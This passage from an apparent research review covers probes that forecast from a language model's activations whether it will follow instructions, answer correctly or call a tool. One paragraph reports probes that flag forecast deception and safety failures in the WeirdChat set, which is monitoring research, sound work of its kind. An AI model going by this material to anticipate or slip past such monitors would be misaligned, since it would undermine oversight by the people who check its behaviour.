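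Heo and colleagues varied the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the phrasing of the prompt to find out what their direction represents. It was more closely related to phrasing than to familiarity or difficulty. They suggest that compliance depends partly on how the model encodes the prompt, which would explain why rewording a request can help even if its meaning stays the same. But a probe that mainly recognises types of instruction would also be sensitive to phrasing, because it has to recognise them from their wording. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that activations give somewhat better estimates of uncertainty than existing methods, but are still inadequate in more complex cases.

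### Before the response or during it

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) also found no general signal of compliance. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on nine tasks, including word counts, JSON format, sentiment and formal style, in three small models. A single probe for all nine tasks was less accurate than the average of the probes specialised for each task (72% compared with 76% for Llama 3.1 8B), and the specialised probes transferred mainly to related tasks.

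Rocchetti and Ferrara disagree with Heo and colleagues about timing. They found that their probes were close to chance at the template tokens before the response. Accuracy rose sharply once the response began and stayed between 85% and 95%. They conclude that models monitor constraints as they write, with little planning beforehand.

However, their data may explain the result at the template tokens. They assembled the responses from existing datasets and text generated by language models, and deliberately included fluent but incorrect responses. In their examples, a request for a sentence with the word "house" has the correct response "I live in a tiny house" and the incorrect one "The rent is too high". The activations before the response are identical for both, so no probe could distinguish them. If most of the data look like this, the experiment doesn't test whether a model's activations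 predict its own compliance.

For banned words, a useful forecast doesn't even require a probe. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and banned the obvious word. Before adding the ban, Rana measured the probability *P₀* that the model would answer with that word. The chance of a violation after the ban rose with it:

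*probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)*

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. The curve describes averages over 40,000 sampled answers, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

The ban worked very unevenly. Among words with a *P₀* of at least 0.8, it lowered a word's probability by an average of 0.90 on prompts where the greedy answer complied, but by only 0.19 where it did not. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana notes. In 27% of the failures, the ban made the word more likely.

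These forecasts are easier than most because the answer is a single word. The probability the model assigns to the banned word at the last prompt token is already close to the probability that it will break the rule. In an essay, by contrast, the banned word could appear at any of hundreds of positions.

The two outcomes also separate late in Qwen2.5-7B, in the last six of its 28 layers. When Rana replaced the activations in these layers with those from the prompt without the ban, the probability of the banned word changed. Replacing activations in early layers had no effect. Heo and colleagues got their best results on new tasks much earlier, at layer 14 of 32 in three of their models. The models and prompts differ, but the difference in depth is another hint that Heo and colleagues' probe detects the type of instruction more than the outcome.

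### Forecasting the answer's activations

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, November 2026) predicts the activations a model will have while it writes an answer, rather than a single label. The target is the average activation over all the answer's tokens at one middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B. He and Jiralerspong trained several predictors on 500,000 prompts from real chat conversations, with four sampled answers per prompt. The simplest is a linear map from the last prompt token's activation. A more flexible one is a neural network applied to a summary of the whole prompt's activations. Two others predict both the average for a prompt's answers and how much those answers will vary.

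They measure accuracy by *R²*, the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast explains. *R²* is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the overall average.

| Test prompts | Linear map | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| WeirdChat | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| IFEval | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The predictors were not trained on WeirdChat or IFEval. On IFEval, He and Jiralerspong also checked whether each forecast was closer to the actual answers to its own prompt than to the answers to any of the other 540. The neural network's forecast passed this test 94.6% of the time.

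He and Jiralerspong do not report whether the answers to the IFEval prompts followed the instructions, so none of this measures compliance. A forecast can match the right prompt by capturing the topic alone, and two essays on the same topic probably have similar average activations even if only one avoids a banned word. If compliance accounted for 1% of the variation, a forecast with an *R²* of 0.68 could miss it completely. A direct test could label the existing answers with IFEval's checking program, train a probe for compliance on their actual activations, and apply the probe to the forecasts.

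They did run this kind of test on WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour. A language model labelled 10,640 answers for behaviours in four groups, among them deception and safety failures. They retrained the predictors with WeirdChat prompts included, and linear probes trained on the activations of real answers scored the forecast activations for new prompts. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare behaviours, probes using the neural network's forecasts ranked answers better in all four groups than classifiers trained directly on the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. By AUROC, a different predictor did best in each group.

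The forecast is computed from the prompt's activations, so it can't add information to them, and any advantage must come from making their information easier to use. The direct classifiers learned from only 1,596 labelled prompts, while the predictor also learned from half a million unlabelled ones. The same approach might help forecast compliance when labelled examples are few.

Much of what these forecasts capture is not specific to one model. Activations from Qwen2.5-7B reading the prompt predicted Qwen3.5-9B's answer activations with an *R²* of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B's own. (Both figures are for the neural network trained on 100,000 prompts.)

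### Predicting a choice

A model's choice of action can be much easier to forecast than its compliance. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models requests and descriptions of software tools, such as a function that sets the volume. They trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, using its activation just before it began to reason. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and above 0.90 in the fourth. Easy cases probably raise these scores somewhat, since some prompts in one dataset list no tools.

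This study labels each prompt by what the model did, whether or not that was correct. When a user said "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and Qwen3-4B correctly replied that it couldn't play the song. If the model had wrongly called the volume tool, a good probe should have given that prompt a high probability. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the activations predict mistakes.

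The early signal isn't always final either. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at its end in a little over 80% of cases. On one dataset, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call at the highest strength made it call a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise would not have. In the "baby Shark" case, the steered model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Steering along an unrelated direction never changed the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so these results don't show that the model had chosen before it began reasoning.

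One of their datasets, When2Call, lists the right action for every prompt: call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. With these labels, researchers could train a probe on the same activations to predict whether the model will choose the right action.

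## How much accuracy is gained by waiting for the answer

Unlike a question-only probe, an answer-reading probe can use the particular answer the model gives and the results of the computation the model does while writing it. The particular answer matters most when the model samples its answer.

### The limit set by sampling

A probe that sees only the question can do no better than predict each question's true success rate. Suppose half of the questions have a success rate of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and the model answers each one once. About 80% of the right answers will come from the easier half, and about 80% of the wrong answers from the harder half. The table shows how a perfect forecast ranks random pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

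| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | Harder half | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Right order |
| Either half | The same half | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | Tied |
| Harder half | Easier half | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Wrong order |

If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and no forecast made from the question alone can exceed that. A detector that reads the answers could also separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so its AUROC could reach 1.

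The limit for other sets of questions depends on how much the success rates vary. If *m* is the average success rate and *d* is the average gap between the success rates of two randomly chosen questions, then:

*highest possible AUROC = ½ + d / (4m(1 − m))*

In the example, half of all random pairs differ by 0.6 and the rest don't differ, so *d* is 0.3 and the formula again gives a limit of 0.80. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *d* is 1/3 and the limit is 0.83. If every question has a success rate of either 0 or 1, the limit is 1. An AUROC of 0.75 can therefore be close to the limit on one set of questions and well below it on another.

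Researchers could estimate this limit from repeated answers, but using only a few would overestimate it. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, five answers will often give an estimated rate of 0.2 or 0.8, which exaggerates the differences between questions.

Combining answers raises the highest possible AUROC. If the questions in the example are yes-or-no and the model returns the majority answer from five samples, the success rates become 0.94 and 0.06, and the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

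### When the prompt fixes the answer

Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the answer, so every question has a success rate of 0 or 1, and the limit on forecasting from the question alone is 1. Anyone with the model's weights can find out what the answer will be by running the model, but an early forecast is supposed to avoid that work, and a linear probe on one activation can't reproduce hundreds of forward passes. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with deterministic decoding, the prompt often provides little information about which path the model's reasoning will take or where it might fail.

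The gap in accuracy between early and late forecasts can have two causes. Some information about whether the answer will be correct may be hard to compute from the prompt, though a better probe might recover it. Other information depends on which tokens are sampled, so no probe can recover it before sampling happens.

Having the answer doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. A probe applied after the model answers "1892" to the question about A. A. Milne still has to detect that the year is wrong. If the model's activations look the same whether it writes a wrong year or a right one, waiting for the answer doesn't make the probe more accurate.

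### An early comparison of the two positions

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They trained one probe on activations at the last token of the input (the "token before generating") and another on activations at the last token of the response, just before the special token that ends it.

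To calculate it, they drew ten answers to a question and grouped those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, then:

*semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ*

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. For ten answers, it is 0 if all have the same meaning, 0.50 if eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. The probe predicts whether the entropy is high or low, and training it requires no reference answers.

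Semantic entropy describes all the answers a model might give, so it has the same value whichever one the model writes. The sampling limit therefore doesn't apply to predicting semantic entropy, but it does apply to using that prediction to forecast whether one answer is right. A model that gives the same answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0, even if the answer is wrong.

Kossen and colleagues found that activations contain information about semantic entropy even before the first answer token. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe probing this early as less accurate. The semantic entropy probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but did not match methods that sample five to ten answers per question.

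### Before and after short answers

Miftakhova and Zaytsev made a broader comparison. Their prompts contain a question and a passage to answer it from, so they mostly test reading rather than recall. The table shows the AUROC of the best probe before and after the answer for each model and dataset.

| Model | SQuAD: before | After | Natural Questions: before | After | HotpotQA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
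| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.692 | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.680 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.802 | 0.834 | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| **Average gain** | | **0.046** | | **0.005** | | **0.065** |

On Natural Questions, waiting gained almost nothing on average. The SQuAD average owes much to the smallest Qwen model, and without it the gain is 0.030. (The paper's text gives the smallest SQuAD gain as about 0.005. That figure compares two Gemma probes trained on sampled error rates, but a Gemma probe trained on greedy labels did better after the answer, which makes the smallest gain 0.018.)

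The largest gain, 0.139, was for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Before the model answered, the best probe scored slightly worse than a count of the words in the prompt (0.595).

For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the early probe was better by 0.042. The answer's activations can draw on everything in the prompt, so the early probe can't have had more information. But the late probe reads only the answer's tokens, and the information it needed was evidently harder to extract from them. The table therefore compares particular probes, and a late probe that reads both the prompt and the answer might gain more from waiting. Mrykhin and Malykh's trained prompt vectors also gave better forecasts than an ordinary linear probe that had the answer, so a probe's design can matter more than its timing.

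Small differences in the table could be chance, since each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.015. The HotpotQA results also need checking. For several models, probes trained on greedy labels have the same AUROC to four digits as probes trained on sampled error rates, which suggests that some figures are copies.

### When the answer is one token

If the answer is a single letter or "yes", the model has done most of its computation by the end of the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tested multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the best AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.744 before the answer and 0.754 after it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was about 0.01 or less for three of four models, but for Qwen2.5-7B the AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.948.

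Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured the gain from one generated token on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained logistic regression on the last layer's activations in four sizes of Qwen3.5, each with and without instruction training.

| Model size | Instruction-trained: before | After one token | Base: before | After one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
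| 0.8B | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 2B | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.771 |
| 4B | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| 9B | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.843 |
| **Average gain** | | **0.005** | | **0.030** |

The average gain from waiting for the answer was 0.005 for the instruction-trained models and 0.030 for the base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction training moves information about correctness to before the answer starts. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the base models' gain comes from the 2B model and the largest base model gained nothing.

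Their work on short written answers shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it gives substantial probability to correct first tokens. They added up the probability of every first token that could begin a correct answer. This total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-trained models, and the share rose with model size. They call these cases commitment failures. In one example, the correct answer is St. Basil's Cathedral, and the model splits a probability of about 0.5 among "Saint", "St" and "C". The most likely single token is "Mos", at 0.31, so greedy decoding always picks it and gets the answer wrong, while about half of sampled answers would start correctly.

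In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fits a correct answer but a later token makes the answer wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Lambert" instead of "Adam Smith". As Yeom and colleagues acknowledge, a high probability on "Adam" doesn't show that Adam Smith was among the model's candidate answers, so the 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the right answer was available. Cases where greedy decoding picked a first token that fits no correct answer are better evidence that it was available, and they made up only 3% to 10% of errors.

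If the model replies in full sentences, the useful moment comes later, because the first few words can be the same for a right or wrong answer, as in "The capital of France is Paris". Yeom and colleagues aligned 500 such replies at the token where the answer begins. The probability of the correct answer's first token separated right from wrong replies best at that point and was no better than chance two or more tokens earlier.

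This measurement doesn't show that the activations lack a signal earlier on, because it covers only the next token, and no name is likely to follow "The". It also requires knowing the correct answer, so nobody could use it as a detector.

### Output confidence and a failed correction

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes predict correctness over the first few tokens of an answer. They trained the probes on 500 TriviaQA questions for seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Position 0 is the last prompt token, and position 4 is four tokens into the response. The last two columns give the best probe at any position and the model's output confidence, which is the probability of its answer adjusted for length.

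| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | Best probe, any position | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

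Roy and colleagues report that the signal peaks before the first token in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. The table doesn't fully support this. Each model's best score across all positions is higher than its scores at positions 0 and 4, so either the peak lies between those positions or the figures come from different layers. A short answer may also have ended by position 4, in which case the probe is applied to whatever the model wrote next.

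The evidence for a decline is also weaker than Roy and colleagues suggest. The smallest p-value, for Pythia-1.4B, is 0.012. They write that this result survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models. But that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so none of the seven differences passes.

Output confidence beat the best probe in five of the seven models, by up to 0.101. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the table.) Confidence needs no training, but it isn't available until the model has answered. Each probe had only about 400 training questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.758 before the model answered, about the same as output confidence here, although the prompts and test questions differed.

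Miftakhova and Zaytsev found the opposite ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, measured after the answer, had an AUROC of only 0.511, compared with 0.712 for the best early probe. The two studies measure output uncertainty differently, and this task is reading instead of recall, but because the results conflict, neither settles whether output confidence is better than a probe in general.

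Roy and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction could correct errors. They added it to the activation at the last prompt token at six strengths, both positive and negative, and let each model answer again. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The direction is the same for every question, so it can't supply Milne's birth year. It could at most help a model recall a year it has already stored.

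A rate of exactly zero is hard to believe, though, because Roy and colleagues also report it when the models sample at a temperature of 0.7, where a second attempt should sometimes succeed by luck, with or without steering. The result may reflect a fault in the intervention or the grading. Kirin's evidence is more credible, though the tests were small. In a small reasoning model, seven ways of choosing a steering direction changed the outputs but did not consistently improve accuracy.

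### Reading the first 48 tokens

A probe can also wait for part of the answer. Kirin studied this in a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

Kirin first cut each response at the line where the model gives its final answer. A later check found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been evaluating a stated answer instead of predicting whether a later one would be correct. Kirin then cut each response after 48 tokens and kept only those in which a text search found no stated answer. On a first set of questions, a probe on the activations from these shortened responses had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

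Harder questions could explain much of that difference, so Kirin ran another test on 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline access to features such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof.

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| The same, plus the activation at the last prompt token | 0.709 |
| The same, plus activations over the prompt and first 48 tokens | 0.758 |

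The last step adds 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089). This is the most direct estimate of the gain from a short wait, because the baseline already includes the activation at the end of the prompt. Some of the gain could still come from earlier prompt tokens, which the final row also includes.

A probe that reads only the question can do no better than chance at picking which of two answers to it is right. Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs after reading only 48 tokens of each answer.

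Much of this signal seems to come from how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining pairs. A classifier that used only the words in the same text did about as well as the probe, ranking 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so a partial answer can help predict correctness without access to activations.

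The result may also be specific to this task. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, and the interval included chance. In a sister model on the logic task, the figure was 57%, again not clearly above chance.

Kirin built a baseline from four complete answers to each question, including how much the answers agreed. Adding the early signal from the 48-token probe did not measurably improve this baseline.

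### Waiting through longer reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied reasoning models that reach one answer, write something like "wait", and try again. They split the reasoning at such words and used another language model to find and grade the answer in each part. Then they trained a probe to predict whether the next answer would be right. The table shows the probe's accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH.

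| Position on the way to the next answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| At the answer | 79% |

Accuracy also rises steeply over the first 10% of the answer, then rises less over the long middle stretch than over the final few lines. The late gain fits a calculation whose result becomes clear only near the end, though the model could also be restating its result just before the answer officially ends.

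These figures include forecasts made after the model had already given an answer, so they don't measure the gain over a question-only forecast. Even at the start of a later attempt, the activations can reflect earlier answers. Comparing only first attempts would show more clearly how much the reasoning adds to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

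Davidov and colleagues checked the forecast at every token. In their setup, a system scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for stopping, and it stops as soon as the probability of a right answer falls below *r*. They prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule does at least as well as deciding from the prompt alone whether to stop.

Suppose *r* is 0.4 and a question's success rate is 0.5. A system that checks only the prompt lets the model answer and earns 0.5 on average. Suppose also that after a hundred tokens the probability of success moves to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. A system that checks again at that point can stop the model when the probability is 0.2 and earn 0.4 instead, so it averages (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

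A single later check can earn more than constant checking. If the probability starts at 0.35, the rule stops at once and earns 0.4. If the system instead waited until the probability became either 0 or 0.7, with equal chances, it would earn an average of (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. For each fixed point, the table shows the accuracy of the best method they tried when the system answers only 10% of the problems.

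| Model | All problems | Best check on the prompt | Best check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Checking throughout helped much more than reading 100 tokens, which helped little or not at all. An answer that passes the last method has been checked up to its final token, so the last column is close to a test of complete answers.

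The comparison probably overstates the value of waiting. All the probes read the final layer, which is rarely the best one for predicting from the question alone. The rule also checks long answers more times, so it tends to reject them, and wrong answers tend to be longer. Davidov and colleagues did not test how much rejecting the longest answers, without a probe, would raise accuracy.

### Which answers widen the gap

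Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that waiting becomes more valuable as answers get longer and need more reasoning. Their main results support the claim about reasoning better than the one about length. HotpotQA's answers are short too, so its larger gap more likely comes from having to combine facts from several documents.

Results on RAGTruth, a collection of long responses written from supplied documents, don't show the expected effect of length. The attention probe's AUROC was 0.562 before the response and 0.564 after it for Llama-2-7B, and 0.652 and 0.653 for Mistral 7B. For Llama-2-13B, it fell from 0.673 before the response to 0.604 after it. All of these scores are low. Although a longer response gives the probe more evidence, one false detail is enough to make a long response incorrect, and a probe that compresses the whole response into one vector may miss it.

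Waiting for the answer probably improves the prediction only slightly for multiple-choice questions and single facts, where the model has little left to work out after reading the question. It should help more on multi-step problems, especially if the model samples its answers and gets many questions right about half the time. HotpotQA and the competition problems in Davidov and colleagues' tests fit this pattern.

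None of these experiments changes only the length of the answer. Researchers could ask the same questions with a request for either a bare answer or full working, using both greedy decoding and sampling. Comparing a probe that reads only the prompt with one that also reads the answer would then show how much of the gap comes from length, reasoning and chance.

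## Question difficulty or the model's own knowledge

Suppose a probe gives a low score to a question about an obscure footballer's birth year, and the model then gets the year wrong. The activation the probe read may have encoded that this model has no birth year stored for the player, or only that the question is about an obscure footballer. Almost any model would get such a question wrong.

For that one question, the forecast is equally good either way. But a probe that measures only difficulty can't help choose between two equally strong models, because it gives a question the same score for both. That score would also stay the same if the model learned the footballer's birth year in later training. And a small text classifier might predict difficulty as well without any access to the model.

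Researchers have used three comparisons to separate the two explanations. The weakest compares the probe with a text-only predictor. If the probe predicts better, the model's activations contain information that the text-only predictor missed, but every large model's activations might contain it. A stronger test compares the probe with an external probe, which reads the activations of another large model. Those activations may also encode that the footballer is obscure. The strongest test makes the same comparison only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where general difficulty should be little help in predicting the answer's correctness.

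### How much the wording predicts

In *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025, later retitled *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*), Seo, Lee and Yeo measure how much the question alone helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect. A text encoder called sBERT turns each question into a vector, and a small neural network learns to predict from these vectors whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, so it can recognise a question's topic but can't store many facts. Seo and colleagues then train the same kind of network on Llama's activations before it answers, and count the gain over sBERT as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

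The text-only predictor can succeed in several ways. One is to use the type of question. In Mintaka, a collection of trivia questions, Llama was right on 73% of yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those that ask for a number. Another is to exploit incomplete answer keys, which some datasets have. Daniel Bernoulli worked in physics, mathematics and medicine, but ParaRel, a set of simple factual prompts, lists only "physics" as correct, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A predictor can learn that answers to questions about fields of work are often marked wrong.

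A question's wording can help predict failures that are specific to one model. For example, a model trained on a lot of science and little history may miss history questions that other models get right, and a text classifier trained on that model's past results can predict these misses from the topic. A good text-only forecast therefore shows that the model's activations aren't needed for the prediction, but not that the same questions are hard for every model.

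Seo and colleagues also removed some of these shortcuts by dropping certain types of question or by testing on topics absent from the training questions. The table shows AUROCs before and after. In Explain, the model describes a subject instead of giving a short answer.

| Dataset | Text-only predictor | Probe on Llama 3 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
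| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The paper gives the difference for the full Mintaka set as 0.085, but its own AUROCs give 0.104. It also lists two values for the text-only predictor on HotpotQA, 0.684 and 0.701.)

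On ParaRel, the text-only predictor achieved 84% of the probe's advantage over chance (0.326 of 0.388). On HotpotQA without comparison questions, it achieved only 23%. Removing shortcuts made both predictors worse on all four datasets. The text-only predictor lost more on three of them, but on Explain the probe lost twice as much as the text-only predictor.

The differences in the last column probably overstate what is specific to Llama. sBERT is unlikely to detect that a footballer is obscure unless the question's wording indicates it, but most large models might. Seo and colleagues' method would count this as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge, even though Qwen or Gemma could detect the same obscurity equally well.

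An entity's fame also explains much of models' stated confidence. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure ones, confidence no longer rose with fame, but it was slightly higher when the model had known the fact (a correlation of 0.134, or about 2% of the variance). Even this small signal may not be specific to each model, because some facts about obscure people are more widely published than others.

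A model's output probabilities can also provide information about that particular model. Seo and colleagues also told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first token. This number had a lower AUROC than the probe on the original datasets but held up better on new topics. On ParaRel, its AUROC was 0.692 on the original data and 0.731 on new topics, while the probe's fell from 0.888 to 0.703. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because one number has little room to encode a question's topic. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter ask a model follow-up questions and train a linear predictor on the probabilities of its replies. They report that this can predict correctness better than linear predictors that use activations.

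On reasoning tasks, probes may not outperform a predictor based on a few simple counts. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. For predictions made before the answer, a predictor using four difficulty features, including the number of premises and prompt length, transferred better than every probe they tried. Kirin likewise found that activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

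### Forecasts from another model

An external probe removes one weakness of the text-only test, because the other model has also learned which names are famous and which calculations are long. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison with fine-tuned language models instead of probes. The forecasting model reads a prompt that names the model to be judged, and its forecast is the probability it gives to the word "yes". Its training data are roughly 10,000 graded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

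Most of Xiao and colleagues' predictors also read the answer. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at telling which of Llama's answers were correct when it could read them (AUROC 0.875 compared with 0.788). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise a wrong answer. The result therefore has little bearing on forecasts made before an answer exists.

They also trained "answerless" predictors, which read only the question. Llama forecast its own results with an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%. But these accuracies are hardly informative. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicts success would do about as well. The AUROCs are more useful:

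| Model whose success is forecast | Forecast by Qwen2.5-72B | Forecast by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen forecasts both models better than Llama does, so comparing the two on one target mixes self-knowledge with general forecasting ability. Averaging over both targets removes the difference in ability, because each model forecasts both itself and the other. The average is 0.755 for a model's forecasts about itself and 0.743 for its forecasts about the other, a gain of about 0.012. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B.

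These gains all favour self-prediction, but each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so they could be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Their data rule out a large advantage on MMLU, but not an advantage of about one percentage point.

Results from other models also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models and compared it with copies each trained on a single model's results. Without access to the answers, the combined version was about 2 percentage points more accurate. It was trained on eight times as many graded results, but most came from models other than the one being predicted, so the models must share many of their strengths and weaknesses.

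### When two models fail on the same questions

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that these shared results make comparisons between models misleading. In their data, pairs of models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80:

| | B right | B wrong |
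|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

An external probe that predicted B's results perfectly, but had no information about A, would predict A's results correctly 80% of the time, and its AUROC would also be 0.80. Among pairs of one question that A gets right and one that A gets wrong, it would rank 64% (0.8 × 0.8) correctly and tie on 32%, with ties counting as half. In practice, probes on a model's own activations do about this well on factual questions, so an external probe could match them using only B's information about whether B itself will answer correctly.

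The agreement rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. On harder questions, 80% agreement is stronger evidence that the errors are related. Llama 3 8B answers about 55% of Mintaka questions correctly, and two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only about half.

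Ashuach and colleagues therefore test the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that one model gets right and the other wrong. In the example, these are the 20 questions in the two cells with 10 each. If a question is hard, both models should be likely to fail, so difficulty alone gives little reason to expect A to succeed rather than B.

### Questions that only one model gets right

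The main experiment uses three models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The factual questions come from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, without the supporting documents, so the models must answer from memory. The maths problems come from MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of school word problems. All models decode greedily.

For each target model, Ashuach and colleagues train linear probes to predict whether it will answer correctly. One probe uses the target's own activations, and the external probes each use another model's activations. These probes read the final token of the question at every fifth layer, and the main AUROC is the average over those layers. Another external probe reads Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces text embeddings rather than answers. The "premium gap" is the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best external probe.

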